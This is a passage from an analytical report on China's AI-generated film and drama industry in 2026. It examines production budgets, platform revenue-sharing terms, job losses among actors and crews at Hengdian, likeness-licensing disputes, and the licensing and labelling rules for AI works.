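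Li's favourite example is a three-minute fight that he says cost 20,000 to 30,000 yuan and would have cost 4 or 5 million by any earlier method. *90万一集的AI长剧，如何炸出芒果130亿市值？* (刘, 2026) gives 30,000 to 40,000. Even 40,000 yuan is only about 13,000 a minute, well below the average for the series, although fights are usually among the most expensive scenes. The figure probably covers generating the scene but not its share of the writing, design and editing.

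刘 reports that computing makes up only a fifth to a quarter of the budget. The other 675,000 to 720,000 yuan an episode presumably went mostly on wages, since nearly a hundred people worked on the series over several months. So even if ByteDance gave its video model away, an episode would cost at most a quarter less, unless the team also shrank.

Cai told 毕 (2026), in *独家｜《后西游记》成本仅为同类S级真人剧几分之一*, that AI's greatest value lies in reusing characters and sets, so that each further episode costs less. Mango TV had 252 character and scene assets for the series at the start of September. By November, with ten episodes out, it had 625, so the team was still designing new assets faster than it had for the opening chapter. Some of them may be for the winter episodes. A story about a journey also keeps moving to new places, so a series set in one tea house would be a better test of Cai's argument.

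### From a computing bill to a budget

*Guixu*, the serial by a lone newcomer, was much cheaper. Xinhua's *China's AI short-drama boom* (2026) puts its computing cost at about 2,000 yuan for each finished minute. Twelve episodes of eight minutes make 96 minutes, so the computing came to:

96 × 2,000 = 192,000 yuan

That is nearly all of the roughly 200,000 yuan spent on the serial. The remaining 8,000 yuan is too little to be fair pay for writing, directing and editing an hour and a half of drama, so the total almost certainly leaves out the creator's own time.

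At the same rate, the computing for a 90-minute film like Sun's would cost 180,000 yuan. This is much less than a film budget because it omits the script, staff, voices, editing and marketing. The table applies other known rates to the same length:

| Basis | Yuan per finished minute | 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| An amateur's serial, all spending | 120–160 | 11,000–14,000 |
| *Guixu*, computing only | 2,000 | 180,000 |
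| *Beyond Wukong*, computing only | 4,500–5,600 | 405,000–506,000 |
| *Beyond Wukong*, whole budget | 22,500 | about 2 million |

An amateur in Shaanxi, a woman whom IT时报 calls Xiao Lin, made 50 episodes of about 150 seconds each in two months, for 15,000 to 20,000 yuan. *Beyond Wukong* cost at least 140 times as much per minute, so a cost figure for "AI drama" means very little without the name of the work.

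Video models are now cheap to use. In early September, their makers were cutting prices to win users, and IT时报 reported that 2K video had fallen to 0.8 yuan a second, or 48 yuan a minute. If one attempt in five is usable, a 90-minute film needs 7.5 hours of generated footage, which would cost 21,600 yuan at that price. But 刘 reports that a single 4K generation can cost more than 100 yuan, and 6,750 attempts at that price would cost at least 675,000 yuan.

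Some people mistake the computing bill for the whole budget, which has already caused trouble for producers. Early this year a story spread that a team had made an 80-episode AI drama about the Han general Huo Qubing for 3,000 yuan. 新民周刊 (2026) found that the work was two shorts, one just over four minutes long and the other just over six. Three people did the core work in four days, with support from a team of nearly twenty. Chen Xiufeng, who runs a Shanghai company that makes AI comic-dramas, says that after the story spread, clients asked him why he needed several hundred thousand yuan.

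Chen says the largest cost is promotion, and AI doesn't reduce it. A company that pays Douyin to promote a serial might take in 10 million yuan but keep only 1 or 2 million as profit. A film on iQIYI or Tencent Video may need less paid promotion because the platform already has subscribers to show it to, though it still competes with everything else on the service.

### How revenue sharing pays

Most of the AI films on iQIYI with known terms earn their money through revenue sharing. The producer gets no fixed price, and the platform pays according to how the film performs. 北京商报's *爱奇艺延长AIGC电影分账补贴至2027年6月 持续支持AI精品影视创作* (2026) sets out the current formula, which multiplies the film's revenue by a percentage:

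- For an exclusive film, the producer's share is 80% on revenue up to 1 million yuan, 100% between 1 and 5 million, and 120% above 5 million.
- For a film that also appears elsewhere, the share is 80% if it has up to three outlets and 60% if it has more.
- A film made with AI throughout gets the 20% bonus on top, which iQIYI extended in November to 30 June 2027.

The next table assumes that each percentage applies only to the revenue within its band, as with income tax. If iQIYI applies the highest rate to the whole amount, it pays more.

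| Revenue of an exclusive film (yuan) | Ordinary payment | Payment with the AI bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.8 million | 0.96 million |
| 3 million | 2.8 million | 3.36 million |
| 5 million | 4.8 million | 5.76 million |
| 8 million | 8.4 million | 10.08 million |

With the bonus, iQIYI pays out more than the film's revenue once that revenue passes 1.2 million yuan. No platform could run its whole service this way for long, but it can be a sensible way to attract films without paying for them upfront.

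The percentages are also less generous than they look, because iQIYI calculates the "revenue" they apply to. Subscribers pay one fee to watch many shows, so the platform has to decide how much of that fee to credit to each. A film that receives 120% of its credited revenue may therefore earn less than one that receives 60%, if iQIYI credits it with a much smaller share of the fees.

Even before AI films arrived, it was hard to make a profit from revenue sharing. Producers of long dramas, mid-length dramas and films publicly reported just over 1.6 billion yuan from it in 2025, up 14% on the year before, but most projects were close to making a loss, according to 文娱价值官's *IP浪潮、AI变革之下，优酷为创作者经济打通完整链路* (2026). If many films only just fail to cover their costs, a large cut in those costs through AI could make them profitable without any more viewers.

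### What the *Soul Ferry* films earned

The *Soul Ferry* films have the best-documented income of any long AI work in China:

| Period | Films | Total income (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| First three days | two | over 3 million |
| By 1 September | two | over 6 million |
| First month | two | over 8 million |
| By mid-November | three | over 14 million |

阿po reports the three-day figure, and 吴 (2026) reports the total for 1 September in *《灵魂摆渡》“浮生梦”AIGC网络故事片分账票房破600万*. iQIYI was still giving the total as over 8 million when the third film came out on 1 October.

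The first two films' income fell quickly, from about a million yuan a day at the start to less than 400,000 a day until the end of August, then under 100,000 a day for the next three weeks. Three-quarters of the first month's income came in the first eleven days. A film without existing fans would probably have a much weaker start, and there is little sign here that it could catch up later.

iQIYI says each of the three films recovered its production cost within a week. Neither iQIYI nor its partner Changxin has published a budget, but the claim sets a rough upper limit. The first two had earned a little over 6 million yuan between them after eleven days, so they probably earned less than that in seven. If the claim is true, they cost under 6 million together, or about 3 million each. An hour at the rate for *Beyond Wukong* would cost 1.35 million, so that is quite possible.

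On these figures, the first two films earned at least 2 million yuan more than they cost to produce. This difference can't be called profit, because "production cost" may leave out marketing, the rights to the series and the fees for the three actors' faces and voices. 吴 reports that iQIYI also co-produced the films, so it was partly paying itself. The platform that made the claim also sells AI production tools.

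The films probably would have covered their costs without the AI bonus. If the totals include the bonus, it made up a sixth of the money, and the first month's income without it would be about 6.7 million yuan, still above the likely upper limit on cost. But the ordinary terms are generous too, and outsiders can't tell whether the films would have covered their costs if iQIYI had kept a normal share.

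*Soul Ferry* is also a poor guide to the average AI film. By mid-November, iQIYI had released nearly 20 AI films that qualified for the bonus, so Gong was probably right in June to expect batches of long works by the end of the year. But 北京商报 gives income only for *Soul Ferry* and describes its results as especially outstanding. If the others had done nearly as well, iQIYI would have had good reason to publish their figures.

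Tencent Video has had a smaller success with its AI micro-drama *Beipai Biji*, which earned 1 million yuan from revenue sharing in its first week in July, according to 阿po. The figure shows that AI work on Tencent Video can earn money, but it doesn't help much in judging the series and film that Sun promised.

### Television and cinemas

Mango TV hasn't published any income for *Beyond Wukong*. Cai told Bi, without giving numbers, that the first five episodes brought in new members, and that the rate among men was higher than he had expected on a service whose audience is mostly women. He also said that advertisers were interested and that the group's shopping service was planning merchandise. Memberships, advertising and merchandise are sensible ways for a platform to profit from a show, but advertisers' interest doesn't guarantee revenue.

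The stock market reacted far more strongly, adding about 13.3 billion yuan to the parent company's value in five trading days, nearly 500 times the season's likely budget. Shareholders who sold in time benefited, but the rise doesn't fund the episodes. The company told the exchange on 1 September that nothing significant had changed in its business. By 11 September its value had fallen about 8.1 billion yuan from its peak, 刘 reports.

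Dong Min, secretary-general of the China Video Industry Association, told Yicai Global that nobody had yet validated the business model of long AI dramas. He added that even good ratings for this series would not mean all such dramas could make a profit. His caution seems right, and it also applies to *Beyond Wukong*, which has ratings and a rough budget but no known income.

The 1.8 million yuan that *Sanxingdui* took in cinemas would pay for just 80 minutes at the rate for *Beyond Wukong*, and Bona, like any producer, received only part of it. The company spent more than two years on the film and has almost certainly lost money on it. It calls the film an experiment and already has another AI feature in production.

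### How many cheap dramas break even

The platforms' plan depends on a few successes paying for many failures, and AI micro-dramas are the only large sample for judging how often AI dramas succeed. The analytics firm DataEye counted 221,900 new AI titles in the first half of 2026 and estimated that 1.3% of them, or about 2,900, broke even, according to 第一财经日报's *1000部AI漫剧仅1部爆款* (2026).

DataEye counts a title as breaking even if it reaches 50 million views. This test is crude because costs vary so much. If both serials earned the same amount per view, Xiao Lin's would need only about a tenth as many views as *Guixu* to recover its cost, so some of the titles DataEye counts as losses may have made a little money. But the general picture is probably right, since IT时报 also cites trade reports that about 90% of AI short-drama companies lose money and that platforms are paying them a falling share.

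If each title has a 1.3% chance of breaking even, a company would have to make 53 to have an even chance that at least one does, assuming their results are independent. A title that only breaks even would not cover losses on the other 52, so the company needs a hit that earns many times its cost. One such hit, *Armed into the Song Dynasty*, has had more than 4 billion views, 80 times DataEye's threshold, though across more than 1,000 episodes. *Guixu* passed 100 million, which is only twice the threshold and would not cover many failures that cost the same to make.

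Long films may be more likely to succeed. They need a distribution licence, and platforms choose which projects to support, so fewer careless works get through. But each failure costs more. A small studio can make 53 cheap serials, but making 53 films at 2 million yuan each would cost 106 million.

### Who pays when a film fails

Under pure revenue sharing, the producer bears the whole loss, but iQIYI's AI programme also lets creators give up some control in return for money. 全天候科技 describes three levels of investment:

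| iQIYI pays | Others pay | iQIYI's say in the work |
|---|---|---|
| 10–30% | 70–90% | its comments are mainly advisory |
| 50–60% | 40–50% | creators must take its comments into account |
| 100% | nothing | creators must take its comments into account |

If a film costing 2 million yuan earns nothing, its makers and their backers lose 1.4 to 1.8 million at the first level and 0.8 to 1 million at the second. Small teams can least afford such losses, so they have the most reason to choose full funding. But funding films in full would make iQIYI something like an ordinary commissioning studio again, which Gong wants to move away from.

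Since June, Youku has offered a different incentive, a bonus for AI web feature films based on how much people watch them after release. An exclusive film can earn up to 1.35 million yuan, which is what an hour would cost at the rate for *Beyond Wukong*. A film that earns the full bonus could therefore recover a decent budget from the bonus alone, but the bonus doesn't protect producers from a loss if few people watch.

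Youku promised in June to take on market risk in advance for its wider content programme. The programme offers guaranteed investment, brand placement and revenue sharing, according to 财经网's *优酷内容合作平台全面升级，五大权益构建内容创作IP化全链路* (2026). A guarantee is worth more than a bonus to a team without savings. ByteDance's reading app Fanqie offers some of this security for cinema films based on its novels. It gives selected projects cash and rights, and encourages deals that combine a basic fee with a share of the takings.

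iQIYI is happy to pay a bonus on AI films that other people mostly finance, but it isn't yet prepared to bet its own main series on them. Its chief content officer, Wang Xiaohui, told analysts that long-form dramas and cinema films would continue to rely mainly on live action.

### What an early test is worth

Chen Youxue's rough versions of whole films could save more money than cheap footage does. Suppose a film costs 2 million yuan and a rough version costs 200,000, and that 30% of the rough work carries over, as Chen estimates for footage. A company tests ten ideas and finishes the best two:

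- ten rough versions cost 2 million
- finishing two films costs 2 × (2 million − 60,000) = 3.88 million
- the total is 5.88 million, compared with 20 million for making all ten

The fairer comparison is with a company that picks two ideas from their scripts and makes only those, for 4 million yuan. The tests cost an extra 1.88 million, so they recover their cost only if the two films chosen with their help each earn at least 940,000 yuan more. The *Soul Ferry* films earned an average of about 4.7 million each, so the tests would have to raise that income by a fifth. That seems achievable if rough versions show which stories work, but much less so if investors judge those versions mainly by how they look.

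Chen thinks once a project looks promising, its backers should consider what to add to it rather than how to cut its costs further. This is a better use of AI than making everything as cheaply as possible. For example, a producer could spend the savings from eight abandoned films on a good actor for the ninth.

### When new models make old footage look dated

Chen Xing says a new model may suddenly make production five or ten times as efficient, so fast progress can reduce these savings for a team that has to redo its early footage.

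For example, if a team has spent 1 million yuan of a 2 million yuan budget and has to redo half of that work, the film costs 500,000 yuan more, or 25%. A rival who starts after the new model comes out gets better pictures from the first day and probably pays less for them. This gives producers a reason to wait, but platforms want films now. iQIYI's time-limited bonus encourages producers to start sooner.

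Some of the work should still be usable when a team switches models. A new model doesn't make the script outdated, and the team can give it the approved portraits and set designs as references. Teams can therefore lose less work by settling the story and designs first and generating the final footage as late as possible. The rough version is also less risky than finished footage, since the team expects to throw most of it away.

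A series still in production while it airs can adopt new models as they are released. *Beyond Wukong* already uses both Seedance 2.0 and its successor, 2.5, and its remaining twenty episodes could benefit from later models. But viewers may notice the change, and the early episodes, which have to attract new viewers, could end up looking the worst.

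## What happens to actors and crews

Liu Chi, the director of *Qiri Fusheng*, says a conventional film crew might have about a hundred people, while ten or fewer can make a film with AI. Nobody has to shoot anything, so the team works more like a post-production company. She told 全天候科技 that even the cinema film she is making needs only 20 to 30 people, including the writers, designers and editors.

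Some producers don't dispute these numbers but are more hopeful about jobs. He Bo of Wannian Pictures argues that the time saved on each project lets the same people finish more works in a year. Li Zhichao, who produced the *Soul Ferry* films, told the same September meeting that people with solid training in writing, directing, editing or design don't need to panic. According to 阿po, he thinks a good cinematographer who no longer carries a camera could soon become an AI director.

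By Liu's figures, the industry would have to make three to five times as many films to employ the same number of people. If AI also halved the time each film took, the industry would have to make roughly seven to ten times as many. Gong forecasts a hundred times as many works, which would be more than enough if somebody paid for them. But fully generated films need no set builders, drivers or extras, however many are made. He Bo and Li could be right about writers and editors, but most of the people on a film set could still lose their jobs.

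### Fewer shoots at Hengdian

The best evidence comes from Hengdian, a town in Zhejiang province with China's largest film studios, where about 150,000 people have registered as extras over the years. In 2025 it was full of micro-drama crews. The following figures come from 关聪 (2026), in *显影｜横店人聚散*, from 闫妍 (2026), in *杨紫吐槽“横店坏马多”，背后真相更扎心*, and from 浙江日报's *读懂横店的转身* (2026):

| Measure at Hengdian | Earlier | Later | Change |
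|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-drama crews filming each week (关聪) | nearly 60, October 2025 | about 20, October 2026 | down two-thirds |
| Micro-drama crews filming (闫妍) | 150, August 2025 | 33, May 2026 | down 78% |
| Micro-drama shoots started (浙江日报) | first quarter of 2025 | first quarter of 2026 | down three-quarters |
| Average crews filming each week (浙江日报) | about 30, first half of 2025 | 22.75, first half of 2026 | down 25% |

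The last row probably covers mainly longer productions, because Hengdian received 4,016 micro-drama crews in 2025, or 77 a week, too many for the row to include them all. If so, shooting of films and ordinary series fell by about a quarter, much less than shooting of micro-dramas.

*AI冲击下的横店* (刘晓洁, 2026) reports that Hengdian received 1,499 micro-drama crews by the end of May, down by at least half from the same period of 2025. This common claim is weaker than the previous one, because 1,499 crews in five months is only about 10% below the average pace of 2025. It can be right only if about three-quarters of 2025's crews had come by the end of May.

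Fewer live-action titles also came out. DataEye counted 5,161 new live-action titles on Douyin in February, just over 2,800 in May and between 1,000 and 2,000 in June. Liu Zun, who heads DataEye's research institute, says some of the spring releases had been filmed earlier. Given these counts, the netcasting association's figure of 86,000 live-action titles for the second quarter seems doubtful, at least as a measure of new filming.

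Pay fell as well, though the evidence comes from individuals:

| Who | Pay in 2025 (yuan) | Pay in 2026 (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang Yichen, micro-drama director, per day | 5,000–6,000 | 2,000–3,000 |
| Wang Yulu, actress, for a part with three lines | 400 | 150–200 |
| Some micro-drama actors, per day | 1,500 | 800 |

*郑州与横店之间* (嗅态, 2026), the source for the actors' day rates, also reports that they worked only four or five days a month from March to May. 闫妍 reports that pay for extras in modern-dress dramas had fallen to 90 yuan a day.

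Day rates understate the loss of income because there is also less work. Wang used to get two or three roles a month and now waits two months for one. If all of these were three-line parts, her acting income fell from about 1,000 yuan a month to less than 100. She has opened a café. Others drive for ride-hailing services, deliver food or play costumed characters for tourists.

Companies cut staff too. Deyu, a Hengdian producer that made more than 400 live-action micro-dramas in 2025, went from over 200 employees to about 30.

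### How much of the fall is due to AI

Some of the fall was a return from a boom in 2025. That year's 4,016 crews were 237.5% more than in 2024, which implies about 1,190 crews in 2024. Hengdian therefore received more micro-drama crews in the first five months of 2026 than in all of 2024. Zhang Xiaoming, an actor there, told 关聪 that 2025 was not a normal year and that some productions worked people for more than 20 hours at a stretch.

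Live-action micro-dramas had also become expensive. Zhang Pengfei, a partner at the production company Chengfeng Polang, told 嗅态 that the cost of one had risen from 200,000 yuan to between 1.2 and 1.5 million, and that top actors charged 50,000 yuan a day. Liu Zun says leading actors' fees took 40 to 50% of some budgets without producing more hits, so he doesn't blame AI for all of the trouble.

The platforms then reduced their payments to producers. Zhang says that a drama with a popularity score of 50 million on Hongguo used to earn its producer 1 to 1.5 million yuan, but only 400,000 to 600,000 yuan on the bill that arrived in mid-February. Some projects had also lost their guaranteed minimum payments. At that score, a live-action drama that cost 1.2 million yuan could no longer recover its budget, but an AI drama that cost 200,000 yuan still could.

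The payment cuts and AI therefore reinforced each other, and their effects are hard to separate. Zhang dates the squeeze from December 2025, before Seedance 2.0 came out, so the new model can't have started it. But his own company is an example of how quickly producers switched to AI. Its live-action orders fell from more than 20 a month to about 10, and in early April it moved about 90% of its staff to AI. It made more than 20 AI dramas that month, so its total output rose even though its actors had about half as many dramas to appear in.

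远灼's *从横店狂飙到好莱坞，短剧产业正在换一种活法* (2026) reports that micro-drama shoots in Los Angeles fell from 30 or 40 a month to about eight, which suggests the problem isn't limited to Hengdian. AI was probably a major cause of the fall in micro-drama filming, but some of the fall would have happened anyway.

In long-form drama, by contrast, too few AI works exist to have replaced many crews. iQIYI had released nearly 20 qualifying AI films by mid-November, and some of those would never have been made if they had to be shot with cameras. Sun described falling investment and fewer series across the industry in June, before any of the summer's AI features had come out. AI may still have hurt long-form drama indirectly by drawing viewers and investors to micro-dramas. 财新网's *2026年已上线55万部微短剧 超94%为AI制作* (2026) describes expensive, slow-to-make series as hard hit by the surge in micro-dramas.

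Official figures are more encouraging. *电视剧行业迎来“稳量提质”关键转折* (白瀛, 2026) cites a report from the regulator's research centre, which found that monthly filings for new dramas stayed at 154 to 165 until May, then rose to the year's high in September. However, a filing only registers a plan, and web feature films made up 49% of filings in the first ten months, against 23% for ordinary series. A 60-minute film needs far less filming than a 30-episode series, and with AI it may need none. Filings could therefore keep rising without creating much new work for crews. 关聪's *影视剧变* (2026), published at the end of November, still described sharp cuts in the output of films and long dramas.

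### Who gets the new jobs

Chengfeng Polang runs each AI production line with five or six people, including the director. Many are recent graduates of vocational colleges, so the new jobs often go to people who have never worked on a film set.

Editors seem to adapt most easily, since they already work at a computer and know which shots a scene needs. Camera crews can find it much harder. A studio in Zhengzhou moved a team of 20 to 30 camera people into an office to try AI, but soon sent them all back. The crew complained of waiting five to ten minutes for each clip, then waiting again if they had forgotten to ask for a detail such as a glint in the eye. On set, they could have filmed two or three episodes in that time. By September, the studio's manager said its AI team had more or less broken up.

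This is only one studio's experience, and the waiting should get shorter. Still, it suggests that a good cinematographer can't become an AI director as easily as Li thinks. Some of the skill carries over, but the daily work is so different that a cinematographer may not want it.

Others have made the change, sometimes reluctantly. At Qidian Interactive, lighting artists, animators and cinematographers help turn their craft into instructions and presets for the company's software. Chen Hao, a technical director with nearly ten years in visual effects, told Sixth Tone, "I don't like AI, but I was forced to use it." One click could sometimes beat two or three days of his work. A Qidian executive says the goal is for every employee to be able to make a drama alone, which would make even a team of five larger than necessary.

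One new occupation is the AI producer. Zhang Zefan, who teaches film and television, told 全天候科技 that leading companies such as Daylight Entertainment and Yaoke have begun advertising for one. The job has no settled definition yet, but he compares it to that of a production manager in animation, who breaks the director's ideas into shots and digital assets, coordinates the people who make them, and controls computing costs and quality. Li wants someone who also understands legal compliance. It sounds like a good job for an experienced producer, but each production needs only one or two, and the advertisements don't show how many positions exist.

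AI work may also help a career less. Jiang Yichen still films real actors, partly because AI micro-dramas often credit only the company, while live-action dramas credit him by name, which helps him get the next job. He had made about ten by November, compared with up to three a month in 2025.

Hengdian is trying to bring crews back. In October it stopped charging rent for more than 130 sound stages, some of which had stood empty for much of the year, and it expects its discounts to cut a crew's costs by about 30%. In November, Douyin announced bonuses of up to 100,000 yuan each for live-action micro-dramas. These measures help a little, but a 30% saving is far smaller than the 90% that some producers expect from AI.

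The studios also charge tourists 388 yuan to star in a short drama. On the busiest day of the October holiday there were 70 to 80 bookings and shoots, enough work for five or six directors. If each booking was for one person, that came to about 31,000 yuan, less than a top micro-drama actor's daily fee in 2025. Hengdian and ByteDance's cloud company, Volcano Engine, plan to build 300,000 reusable digital assets in five years, including digital extras.

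### Selling a face, a voice or a performance

With AI, a producer can get a character's face, voice and movement from different people instead of hiring one actor for all three, as in an ordinary drama. The *Soul Ferry* actors licensed their faces and recorded their own voices. The Hong Kong actor Lawrence Ng, 62, licensed the likeness of his 20-year-old self for an AI film and didn't have to take part in making it, according to China Daily's *AI doubles of veteran stars spark debate* (2026). His contract limits use of the likeness to that film. He called the pay considerable.

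Joey Wong, who retired from acting in 2004, made a similar deal for an 87-second game trailer. Guo Yanmin, a professor at the Communication University of China, expects retired and older actors to be keener on such licences than stars at their peak. He also points out that the appeal depends on nostalgia, and many younger viewers don't know the films that made Wong and Ng famous.

Performance transfer is the opposite arrangement, because viewers never see the actor's own face. This helps talented actors whom casting directors usually overlook, such as those *Qitan*'s producer advertised for. But it probably weakens their bargaining power, because viewers can't become fans of someone they never see, and a producer could use a different performer in the sequel without changing the character's face.

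In China Daily's *Job concerns rise as AI-generated actors take roles* (2026), Li Xiaolong, a young actor in Shanghai, says that work is already harder to get without a strong personal following, and that even day jobs paying over 1,000 yuan have become scarce. Licensing actors' faces for AI productions could widen the gap between stars and newcomers. Because it takes little of a star's time, one star could appear in several films at once, including in young roles that would otherwise go to newcomers.

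Forecasts about acting vary widely. Guo thinks wholly generated actors will eventually cause more disruption than digital doubles of famous actors. Experts quoted in *AI database to create actors' digital doubles fuels online debate* (Jiang, 2026) thought AI might suit only certain genres, such as science fiction and historical drama, and was unlikely to replace human actors fully. The figures from Hengdian show that many actors can lose work long before AI replaces all of them, though they can't show which forecast is right.

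### iQIYI's artist database

On 20 April, iQIYI said that more than 100 performers had joined an artist database inside Nadou Pro. Liu Wenfeng, a senior vice-president, named several, including Ma Su, Cheng Taishen and Chen Zheyuan, according to City News Service's *iQIYI's AI Actor Database Sparks Debate as Over 100 Artists Sign Up*. TechNode's *iQIYI's AI Artist Library faces growing storm as actors deny authorization* (2026) reports that the company planned to build digital avatars of performers from authorised data.

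Actor Zhang Ruoyun's studio said the same day that he had never signed any AI-related authorisation and that its lawyers were following up. Yu Hewei's studio issued a similar statement, and representatives of Wang Churan and Li Yitong also issued denials.

Gong replied that afternoon that Zhang and Yu were not in the database (gmt8press, 2026). The next morning some media outlets published a correction saying Zhang, Yu and Wang had not joined. iQIYI reposted it and said it had listed nobody without consent. The studios' denials and iQIYI's answer are therefore compatible, and there is no good evidence that the company listed these three against their will. A Yicai reporter, also named Zhang, found 117 artists on the platform.

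The performers who did join had agreed to less than many people assumed. Gong said that being listed meant only that a performer was willing to consider AI projects, and that each project would need its own authorisation, like a contract for an ordinary film. Liu told AFP, "We are not currently licensing the likeness of actors" (*Outrage in China after streaming site debuts AI actor 'database'*, 2026). He described the database as a way for creators and actors to find each other, and said actors would have to approve both the drama and the individual shots.

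This is much more modest than a library of ready-made digital actors. iQIYI could have avoided some of the anger by explaining it properly at the launch. Gong made things worse by suggesting that fully human-made work might become "intangible cultural heritage". That was an unfortunate choice of words from a company that employs actors, because in Chinese the phrase suggests a relic worth preserving.

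Actors who could approve every shot would have strong control over what viewers see, but not necessarily over their own data. Li Zhenwu, a Shanghai lawyer, told AFP that once a platform trains a model on an artist's images, it is hard to rule out leaks or further unauthorized training. A good contract would have to cover the recordings and any model trained on them, as well as the finished film.

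### Unauthorised likenesses

Many disputes involve actors who never agreed to the use of their likeness. According to Li (2026), in *Chinese actress Zhao Liying's lawsuit spotlights AI misuse*, Zhao, one of China's best-known actresses, has sued Douyin's operating company and the operator of Hongguo over the alleged use of hers. Users had posted clips from AI micro-dramas on Hongguo with characters who resembled her in face and voice. A Beijing district court scheduled a hearing for 10 November.

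China's Civil Code defines a portrait as an external image by which people can identify a specific individual, so a likeness doesn't have to be exact. Li Yunkai, an intellectual property lawyer, says the main question is whether the general public can recognise the person, and that viewers' comments can count as evidence. He adds that distributors may be liable as well as producers, and that a humiliating storyline could also infringe the person's right to reputation.

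The Code extends similar protection to voices. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court said in an opinion that someone who trains AI on a person's voice without consent, imitates its tone and pronunciation, and generates speech that people can recognise as that person's may infringe the person's rights. The opinion should help voice actors, who have jointly protested on social media about unauthorised AI copies. One of them, Ji Guanlin, says people have used her voice this way.

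In November the broadcasting regulator began a two-month campaign against problems in micro-dramas, including what it calls "face theft" and "voice theft". Enforcement may matter more than new principles, because platforms tend to publish first and deal with complaints later, and suing is expensive, as the cultural researcher Zhang Peng points out.

The law also looks more useful to stars than to extras. Thousands of viewers can confirm that a generated character looks like Zhao Liying, but hardly anyone would recognise an extra from the background of a palace scene. An extra whose face ends up in a digital crowd may never find out, and would have trouble proving it in court.

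## Licences, labels and prizes for AI-made films

A company that has finished a long AI film still can't release it in China without official approval. AI works go through the same system as filmed ones. The approval they need depends on their length and on where people will watch them:

| Work | What it needs before release | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Micro-drama with a large budget or sensitive subject | Micro-drama Distribution Licence | national or provincial broadcasting regulator |
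| Micro-drama with a medium budget | approval number | usually the provincial regulator |
| Micro-drama with a low budget | programme number | the platform itself |
| Online series or web feature film | Network Drama/Film Distribution Licence | national or provincial broadcasting regulator |
| Television series | television drama distribution licence | national or provincial broadcasting regulator |
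| Cinema film | public screening permit | national or provincial film authority |

The three micro-drama categories come from measures that took effect on 1 September 2026. The measures define a micro-drama as a serial with episodes of under 20 minutes, according to the full text in 新京报's *《微短剧发展管理办法》公布 9月1日起施行* (2026). Yang Haitao of iQIYI later placed the dividing line for AI storytelling at the same length. A low-budget AI serial with longer episodes is therefore harder to make, and its makers can no longer rely on a platform's own check.

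### What a licence shows

iQIYI's claim of a "first" for *Qitan* was based on the film's Network Drama/Film Distribution Licence, according to TechNode. The licence means that reviewers found the film's content acceptable, but it doesn't certify the film's quality or how much of it was made by AI. It was still useful news for investors because it showed that a film with no camera footage could pass through the ordinary licensing system.

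*Tai Sui* was already online by then, so the claim must depend on the type of licence or on how iQIYI classifies the two films.

Slow review could explain part of Tencent's delay, but probably not all of it. The regulator has 20 days to decide on a micro-drama that needs a full licence, and the film authority has 30 days for a cinema film. If long online works take about as long, one round of review wouldn't explain a delay of more than two months. Reviewers can ask for changes, though, and the producer then has to resubmit the work.

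*Sanxingdui* needed a different approval, a public screening permit, because China's Film Industry Promotion Law bars cinemas from showing a film without one. The permit is known as the "dragon seal" after the emblem that appears before the film. Since *Sanxingdui* was released in cinemas, the film authority must have approved it. A month before it opened to nearly empty cinemas, 全天候科技 pointed out that passing review doesn't prove there is a market.

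The law also requires a new review if a producer changes a film's content after getting the permit. Bona finished its final version only a week before the opening, so either the approval came very late or the last changes were technical, such as better images. AI lets a team keep improving a film until just before release, but the permit system was designed to approve finished works.

### Reviewing a series while it airs

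Regulators tried another method with *Beyond Wukong*, reviewing its episodes in batches. Mango TV submitted each batch when it was finished and broadcast it once it had passed. A Chinese television drama normally has to be complete before the regulator reviews it and a channel schedules it.

Zhou Kui, who studies online video at the Communication University of China, wrote in Guangming Daily that it was the first long series to use this method. In his view, producers used to settle everything before broadcast because reshooting was expensive, and AI removes most of that expense.

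Five acceptable episodes don't guarantee an acceptable series, because a reviewer who has seen only the opening can't tell what will become of the characters or what the whole story will mean. Zhou therefore thinks officials need to examine the outline, the characters' relationships and the overall direction more thoroughly before the first broadcast. In later reviews, they can then check that the makers have kept to the plan.

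This limits how far viewers can influence the story. Mango TV could probably give a popular side character more scenes, but turning the monk into the villain might require going back to the regulator. Zhou also sees an artistic reason for limits, because instant reactions show what people like now but not whether a slowly developed character or a long-planned twist will work.

The method also creates commercial problems. Advertisers and channels usually sign contracts for a complete series, but this one arrives in batches. If a later batch failed review, the story would stop in the middle. If the makers revise an episode after it airs, someone has to decide whether the first version, the revised one or an overseas cut is the official work for contracts, archives and copyright.

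In mid-September, 全天候科技 reported that the remaining 25 episodes would not come out until the winter holiday, but five of them were out by early November.

The regulator wants to review more dramas during broadcast. Guangming Daily reported that Feng Shengyong, who heads the regulator's television drama department, listed this among its planned improvements, along with shorter review times and simultaneous national and provincial review. If Tencent's series was eligible, the company could perhaps have released a few episodes by September and finished the rest later. It released none, which is slight evidence that even the opening episodes weren't ready, or that Tencent preferred to wait for the whole series.

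### Labels for viewers and labels in the file

Since 1 September 2025, AI-generated content in China has had to carry a label. The China Internet Information Office's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out the duty, which the office issued jointly with the broadcasting regulator and the ministries for industry and public security. The Chinese text covers text, pictures, sound, video and virtual scenes, and distinguishes two kinds of label:

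- An explicit label is one that people can easily notice, such as words on the screen.
- An implicit label is information in the file's data, which viewers don't normally see.

A video's explicit label must appear in the opening frame and near the player, and may also appear in the middle or at the end.

A visible mark on every generated clip would ruin a long drama, so the measures let a studio ask the model company for clips without one. The studio must first accept responsibility for labelling the result, and the model company must keep a record of the request for at least six months. When the studio uploads the finished drama, it must declare the drama AI-generated, and the platform checks the file data and shows viewers a notice.

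The micro-drama measures are stricter, requiring a notice in an obvious place in every episode. They don't apply to long-form drama, but the regulator's deputy head, Liu Jianguo, said at a press conference on 17 September that all broadcast and online programmes made with AI must carry a label. 澎湃新闻's *广电总局：使用AI的广电视听节目必须添加标识，严禁AI魔改* (2026) shows that officials had television and online dramas in mind as well as micro-dramas.

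*Taohuatan Ji* kept its notice on screen throughout, which is more than the general rule requires. A notice in the opening frame is much easier to miss, especially for people who see a short excerpt on another app. This may be another reason some of *Qitan*'s viewers took its characters for real actors.

The label also doesn't show how much AI a drama contains. A series with real actors and one AI-generated battle scene could have the same label as a fully AI-generated series. Most of iQIYI's dramas in production combine live action and AI-generated footage, so the label may soon be so common that viewers learn very little from it.

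Authorities enforce the labelling duty. In February 2026 the Cyberspace Administration concluded investigations into several platforms that had carried unlabelled AI content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms*.

### Stricter rules for AI drama in 2026

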